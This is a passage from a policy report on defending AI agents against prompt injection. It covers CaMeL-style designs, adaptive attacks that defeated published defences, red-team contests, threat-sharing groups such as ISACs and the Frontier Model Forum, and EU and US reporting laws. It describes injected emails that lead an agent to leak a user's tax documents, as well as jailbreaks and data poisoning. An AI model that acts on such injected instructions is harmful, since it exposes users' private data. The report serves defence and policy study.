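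Such a design fits Kerckhoffs's principle, and publishing it can also help rivals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the design as particularly suitable for businesses that cannot retrain the models they use. Those businesses gain little from learning that another developer has retrained its own model.

Researchers have less evidence about CaMeL than about the defences that failed. Nasr and colleagues did not test it or similar designs because, in most of their chosen tasks, the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, so the attacks were certain to fail. This is a strong argument for the design in those tasks, but the remaining tasks were left untested. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* still treated it as unknown whether such designs would withstand a strong attacker who knew their policies, and set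 out a method for testing this.

Nasr and colleagues point out that these protective designs suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. An agent cannot fully plan in advance if the user asks it to read a message and do whatever the message requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programming language the first model uses makes it hard to prove where information can flow. A badly written policy could also leave a gap, and publishing the exact policy would then help attackers find it.

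### Weaknesses that stay hidden without outside tests

Outsiders could study the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated, which they cannot do with a confidential fix. If the creators of those defences had kept them private and reported only the near-zero attack success rates, others would have had little reason to doubt the figures. An AI company that adds a secret classifier to its agent and tests it only on old attacks could overestimate its protection in the same way, and its customers would have no way to find out.

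Google's work shows that a company can find such a weakness in its own defences if it tests them hard enough. Outsiders can't tell which companies test that hard, and may find it increasingly difficult to run the tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that common tests no longer revealed much about the company's latest models, so the company relied on its own attacking model, as it had for Atlas.

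Independent researchers often have weaker tools. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that its attacks were hard to compare with earlier ones because few researchers had released runnable versions. In one comparison, a public attack program succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own program succeeded in 6. The numbers are small, but someone with only the public program would have missed most of the known weaknesses.

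Stronger public tools would also help attackers. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged this risk but judged it more dangerous to leave developers relying on defences that only appeared to work. They also recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in a system. A company could do that under a confidentiality agreement, which would let outsiders test a defence properly without making it public. Customers would then need to know at least who tested the defence, how many attempts the testers made and how much they knew about it.

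### The comparison that nobody has made

No experiment has compared developers that publish their fixes with developers that keep them secret. The competitions show that an attack on one model often works on others, but not whether telling the other developers would have led them to repair their agents before criminals found the same attack. The tests of defences do not measure how many real attackers would read a published description or how much time it would save them.

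Prize contests are also an imperfect model of real criminal attacks. Contestants win money for the number or speed of their successes, face no risk of arrest and can practise openly. Criminals choose their victims by what they can steal, and they may need to learn which tools an agent has before attacking it. A few skilled contestants found a large share of the successful attacks, so the results could change if even a few of the participants were different.

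The recurring contests could provide better evidence about sharing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan had held six rounds of the contest on attacks hidden in outside material by August 2026. After the next round, it could privately give a randomly chosen half of the attacks to all the participating developers, including those whose models had not faced them. It could then test the developers' next models on both halves and on new attacks of the same types. Any greater improvement against the shared half would show how much sharing helps and how quickly. The new attacks would show whether the benefit extended to attacks the developers had not seen. This trial would not measure what attackers gain from publication, because none of the attacks would be public.

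## What closed threat-sharing groups exchange and how well they work

A developer that does not want to publish a fix can still tell other defenders about it privately. Companies in sectors such as banking and energy have exchanged warnings about ordinary security threats in closed groups since the late 1990s, and researchers have measured some of the results. The leading AI companies started their own group in 2025, but outsiders know much less about how well it works.

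### How an ISAC works

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership organization through which firms exchange security information. Most ISACs serve one sector, such as water, finance or healthcare, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. ISACs usually check that applicants belong to their sector, and many charge a fee.

A bank that catches an email with a malicious attachment can send its ISAC the sender's address and a hash of the file. The ISAC's analysts compare this with other reports and pass it on, so other banks can block the file the same day. The bank can usually ask the ISAC to withhold its name, so it can warn competitors without admitting it was targeted.

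The warning also carries a label that limits what recipients may do with it. Many groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four colours:

- **Red** information is only for the people taking part in the exchange.
- **Amber** information may go to people in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients, if they need it to protect themselves. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- **Green** information may go to the wider community of defenders but not to the public.
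- **Clear** information may go to anyone.

The email agent's developer could label the stranger's message "amber" so that rivals could test their own agents with it, and label the dates of exposure "clear". The labels depend on trust because they cannot stop a recipient from leaking the message.

Anonymous reports work less well in a small group. If only two members make an agent that controls a web browser, a report about such an agent almost identifies its source.

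AI developers would also need more from a sharing group than banks do. When an ISAC warns banks about a flawed product, the product's supplier writes the fix. AI developers are the suppliers, so each has to write its own fix, and a warning that describes only the attack leaves them with most of that work.

### How little threat feeds overlap

Conversations inside an ISAC are hard to study, so researchers have mostly measured threat feeds, which are lists of internet addresses, domain names and file hashes that someone has linked to attacks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared a wide range of public and commercial feeds. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) summarizes that study and several others, which found that the overlap between any two feeds was often very small and never more than 10%, and that most entries appeared in only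 one feed.

Bouwman and colleagues then examined two of the most expensive commercial feeds. Vendors of such feeds charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and restrict who may see the data, but one researcher got access while interning at a subscriber. The two feeds contained 420,173 entries from 2013 to 2018. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the entries for those groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of entry. When both vendors listed the same item, one listed it about a month after the other. Across all the data, the overlap was at most 13%, according to *Commercial threat intelligence*, a post about the study.

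If the vendors had found equally large random samples of the attackers' addresses and files, an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% would mean that each had found only about 5% to 8% of the total. But the samples were not random, because the vendors watch different customers' networks, and this would make the overlap smaller than chance alone would. Their true coverage could therefore be higher, but it was probably still far from complete.

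Low overlap gives AI developers a reason to share, because companies that see different attacks can learn a lot from one another. But it also means a company that joins one group should not assume it will hear about most known attacks. Exact matching would understate the overlap between collections of prompt injections, because attackers can easily reword them.

Buyers of the commercial feeds did not seem to mind the gaps in coverage. The 14 security professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed cared more about saving their analysts' time. They preferred a small, well-chosen set of warnings to a long list full of false alarms.

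A larger membership does not guarantee more new information either. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members, the largest of its kind known at the time. The group mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Its automated quality check kept false alarms low but relied on existing security tools to confirm that a domain was malicious, so it often rejected domains that members submitted. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the domains on the group's blocklist concerned COVID-19, and most of the rest were used for ordinary abuse such as phishing.

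The small part of the blocklist that did concern COVID-19 was more valuable because a larger share of it was new. *Helping hands* reports that existing detection systems had already flagged 25.1% of those domains when the group listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole blocklist. A group for AI developers could avoid the coalition's mistake by running each submitted attack against several agents instead of asking whether someone else had already confirmed it.

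None of these figures measures how many attacks the recipients prevented. The studies covered feeds and an open volunteer group, so an ISAC whose members know one another could do better or worse.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI models. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts sharing to members and lists three categories:

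- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. Examples include jailbreaks, malicious inputs and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain access to it without permission. Members can share the identity of suspected attackers and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

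The tax-document attack seems to fit the first category, because a prompt injection is a malicious input. But the Forum describes its purpose as managing key risks to national security and public safety, and the theft of one person's tax documents might not qualify. The agreement also covers only information "unique to frontier AI", which probably excludes a broken permission check in a harness, because any software can have one.

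The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members successfully shared information in all three categories. It mentions vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols", and states that the exchange helped members make their models safer. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) again refers to "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any.

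Outsiders cannot check any of this because the Forum has not published how many items members shared, which companies contributed them, how soon after discovery they shared them, or which products changed as a result. Even a yearly count of shared attacks, with the median delay between discovery and sharing, would let outsiders judge whether members used the agreement regularly, and it would hardly help an attacker.

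Guan's report about coding agents is a partial test of how well members share warnings. Anthropic received the report seven months after the agreement, and Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, were also members, yet the researchers had to alert each company themselves. Anthropic may have thought the flaw fell outside the agreement, or it may have been waiting for the researchers' permission to share their work. It may also have shared the report, but the warning never reached the right teams.

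### Whether members share fixes or only attacks

None of the agreement's three categories is for fixes. The reference to "enhanced safety protocols" suggests that members have exchanged some defensive methods. The Forum has also used the shared information to write guidance and assemble test data on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, but that work concerns biological and cyber misuse. The Forum has not published any mention of one member giving another a fix for prompt injection.

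The Frontier Model Forum lets members use shared information in nine ways, all for safety or security. A member may use a shared attack to test its models, repair flaws in its own systems, improve its defences against known attacks, or generate training examples that address a known gap. In all of these uses, the member receives an attack and builds its own defence. Sharing attacks still has value, since competitions have shown that attacks on one model often work on others. But a member that receives only the stranger's email must work out for itself that limiting recipients would stop the theft, and it will not learn which repairs the first developer tried and abandoned.

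Members also worked together in 2026 to respond to rivals that copy their models. In what Meserole calls adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on huge numbers of answers from a more capable model, against its owner's wishes. The copy can gain many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Members can share signs of copying more easily than product flaws because they are victims of the same outsiders and do not have to admit a mistake to competitors. Stopping the copying also protects their revenue. This cooperation is therefore weak evidence that members would tell one another about embarrassing flaws in their agents.

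The Forum does publish some advice on agents. Its June 2026 brief, which drew on discussions with its members' security experts, recommends that a high-risk agent never combine three abilities: reading private data, reading material from untrusted sources, and communicating with the outside world. The email agent in this example has all three. The brief suggests removing one, for instance by letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders. It also describes a safeguard that stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because an attacker can hide stolen data in a made-up address.

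A small developer could use this advice immediately, but the Frontier Model Forum took most of it from work companies and researchers had already published. The brief does not link any measure to a particular flaw or give test results. A developer can use it to design a safer agent, but not to find out whether its current agent has a weakness that a member has already fixed.

### Who is outside the group

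The six members build many of the most widely used models, but far more companies build agents. The developers of OpenCode, for example, were not members when they silently fixed a critical flaw. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". Small developers, open-source projects and university researchers would have to wait longer, although academics and other outsiders found many of the flaws described in the case reports.

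Deployers are the businesses and public bodies that run agents for their own staff or customers. The Forum's June brief makes them responsible for sandboxes, access limits and monitoring, but the sharing agreement gives them no access to the attacks that those measures have to stop. Many have few people to do this work. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that a significant share of local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. Local governments have also had to take on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for their ISAC. The pilot will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, but it does not tell them about flaws in OpenAI's agents.

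Keeping the group small reduces the risk of leaks, and the Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the people who can act on a warning. But in the earlier worked example, the companies left out of private sharing faced most of the remaining danger.

Another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, might reach some of these companies. Technology firms formed it in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026), and in August it announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would cover threats to agents (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The exchange's value to open-source projects will depend on whether they can join at little cost and whether large developers share information about recent attacks.

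### The American plan for an AI-ISAC

The US government has encouraged AI companies to share security information since before the Forum's agreement. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook explaining how AI companies could voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency might do with the reports. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape the playbook in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

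The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for an AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would help AI companies exchange information on threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models, and brief the government. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo was still moving through government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov reports that officials were still discussing how government and industry would share leadership, and wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. There is no later public account of the plan's progress, and the AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened.

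Existing ISACs doubt that AI needs a separate ISAC. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its committees and exchanges information with other ISACs through a national council. The government can already use these channels to share any intelligence it has about AI threats. Meserole also told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) instead argues for a new centre to bring together information on AI threats.

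IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but its argument is strong for attacks carried out with AI, since a bank has to stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI agents. A prompt injection that works on several companies' agents is a flaw in a type of product, and the people who can fix it work for a few developers that no single ISAC covers. A group inside an existing ISAC could serve them if the main developers joined.

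In July 2026, the government also set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities that advanced models have discovered. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not name them. The group is meant to coordinate repairs to software such as hospital and banking systems, so flaws in AI agents may fall outside its scope.

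President Trump's AI task force may be a better place to discuss such flaws, but CISA has had no visible role in it. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA, which had spent years building relationships with them. CISA has since lost more than a thousand employees, including many key experts in areas such as AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The 2025 playbook asks companies to send their reports to this weakened agency.

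### The 2015 law that protects sharing

A company that tells competitors about an attack could worry that a customer will sue it for disclosing data, or that a regulator will treat the conversation as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government, protects them from liability for doing so, and exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

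The law defines both terms broadly. An indicator can describe a security flaw, a way of exploiting one, or a way of tricking a legitimate user into defeating a security control. A defensive measure can be any technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to an information system. On a plain reading, the stranger's email would be an indicator and the limit on recipients would be a defensive measure, so the law protects sharing the fix as well as the attack. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon is less clearly covered, because it may not threaten any information system.

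As of 5 December 2026, the law was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026) and has otherwise kept it in force with short extensions. A law approved in September set the current expiry date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

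Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the law in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes one. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only with provisions to prevent CISA from limiting free speech. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. The dispute has little to do with whether sharing works, but it makes the law a poor basis for a permanent group. A company's lawyers may hesitate to approve a routine exchange if its legal protection could lapse the following week.

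### Whether antitrust law prevents sharing

AI developers compete for the same customers, and competition authorities distrust private meetings between rivals. A conversation about a security flaw could move on to release dates or prices. Members might also agree to publish less. In 1986, the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of dentists who had jointly refused to give X-rays to insurers. Developers that agreed to hide test results from business customers could face a similar complaint, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies when they share security information but doesn't cover joint decisions to withhold it.

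The usual view is that a well-run exchange of technical security information does not raise antitrust problems. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing, because such information is technical and unlike the price or output data that helps companies collude. The 2015 exemption put much of this into law. The Forum says its agreement ensures compliance with antitrust law, and the agreement limits several permitted uses to "safety and security purposes only".

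Antitrust and export control law still leave some uncertainty about which security information companies may share. In his June testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on this and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Sharing a list of accounts that are copying a model could help members defend themselves, but it could also look like an agreement to refuse certain customers. Sharing attack text or the design of a fix is much less of a legal problem. Antitrust law is therefore a reason for members to limit what they discuss, but a weak reason not to warn a rival about a prompt injection.

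### Duties to report to authorities

Governments can also require companies to report. The Forum distinguishes reporting from sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions. A report follows a particular incident and usually goes only from the company to an authority. The table compares three laws that could apply to agent developers.

| Law | What a company must report | Who receives the report | When the duty began |
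|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national cyber incident team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
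| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most relevant to ordinary agent flaws. A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and must tell affected users. The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence of malicious exploitation, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it, and neither does a flaw that the company's own staff find first. The coding-agent and sandbox flaws that Guan reported have no known victims, so on the public evidence they would not have required a report even if the duty had already begun. The Act covers installed software and the remote services it depends on, but generally not an agent that people use only through a website.

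The other two laws have a much higher threshold. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. A large theft of personal data through an agent might qualify, but a flaw that has harmed no one would not. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems. SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, and models that escape their developer's control. It would almost certainly not cover the theft of one user's tax documents.

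Even a report that meets the threshold may never reach another developer. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. EU authorities must protect confidential business information they receive under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the national teams pass reports to one another but does not list rival developers as recipients. If the email agent's developer reported the stranger's attack to every required authority, a competitor with the same weakness could still hear nothing about it. The Frontier Model Forum cannot automatically pass these reports on to other developers, because it has no role in mandatory reporting. It has also warned that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to new reporting duties.

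Mandatory reporting may expand in the United States. On 12 November 2026, the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes reports that the task force also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. The task force adopted no rule.

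From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of covered products to publish information about flaws they have fixed once an update is available, including a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and what users should do. A company may delay publication if it can justify why publishing would do more harm than good, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. The maker of an installed coding agent sold in the EU would then normally break the law if it fixed a flaw and never disclosed it, even if no one had exploited the flaw.
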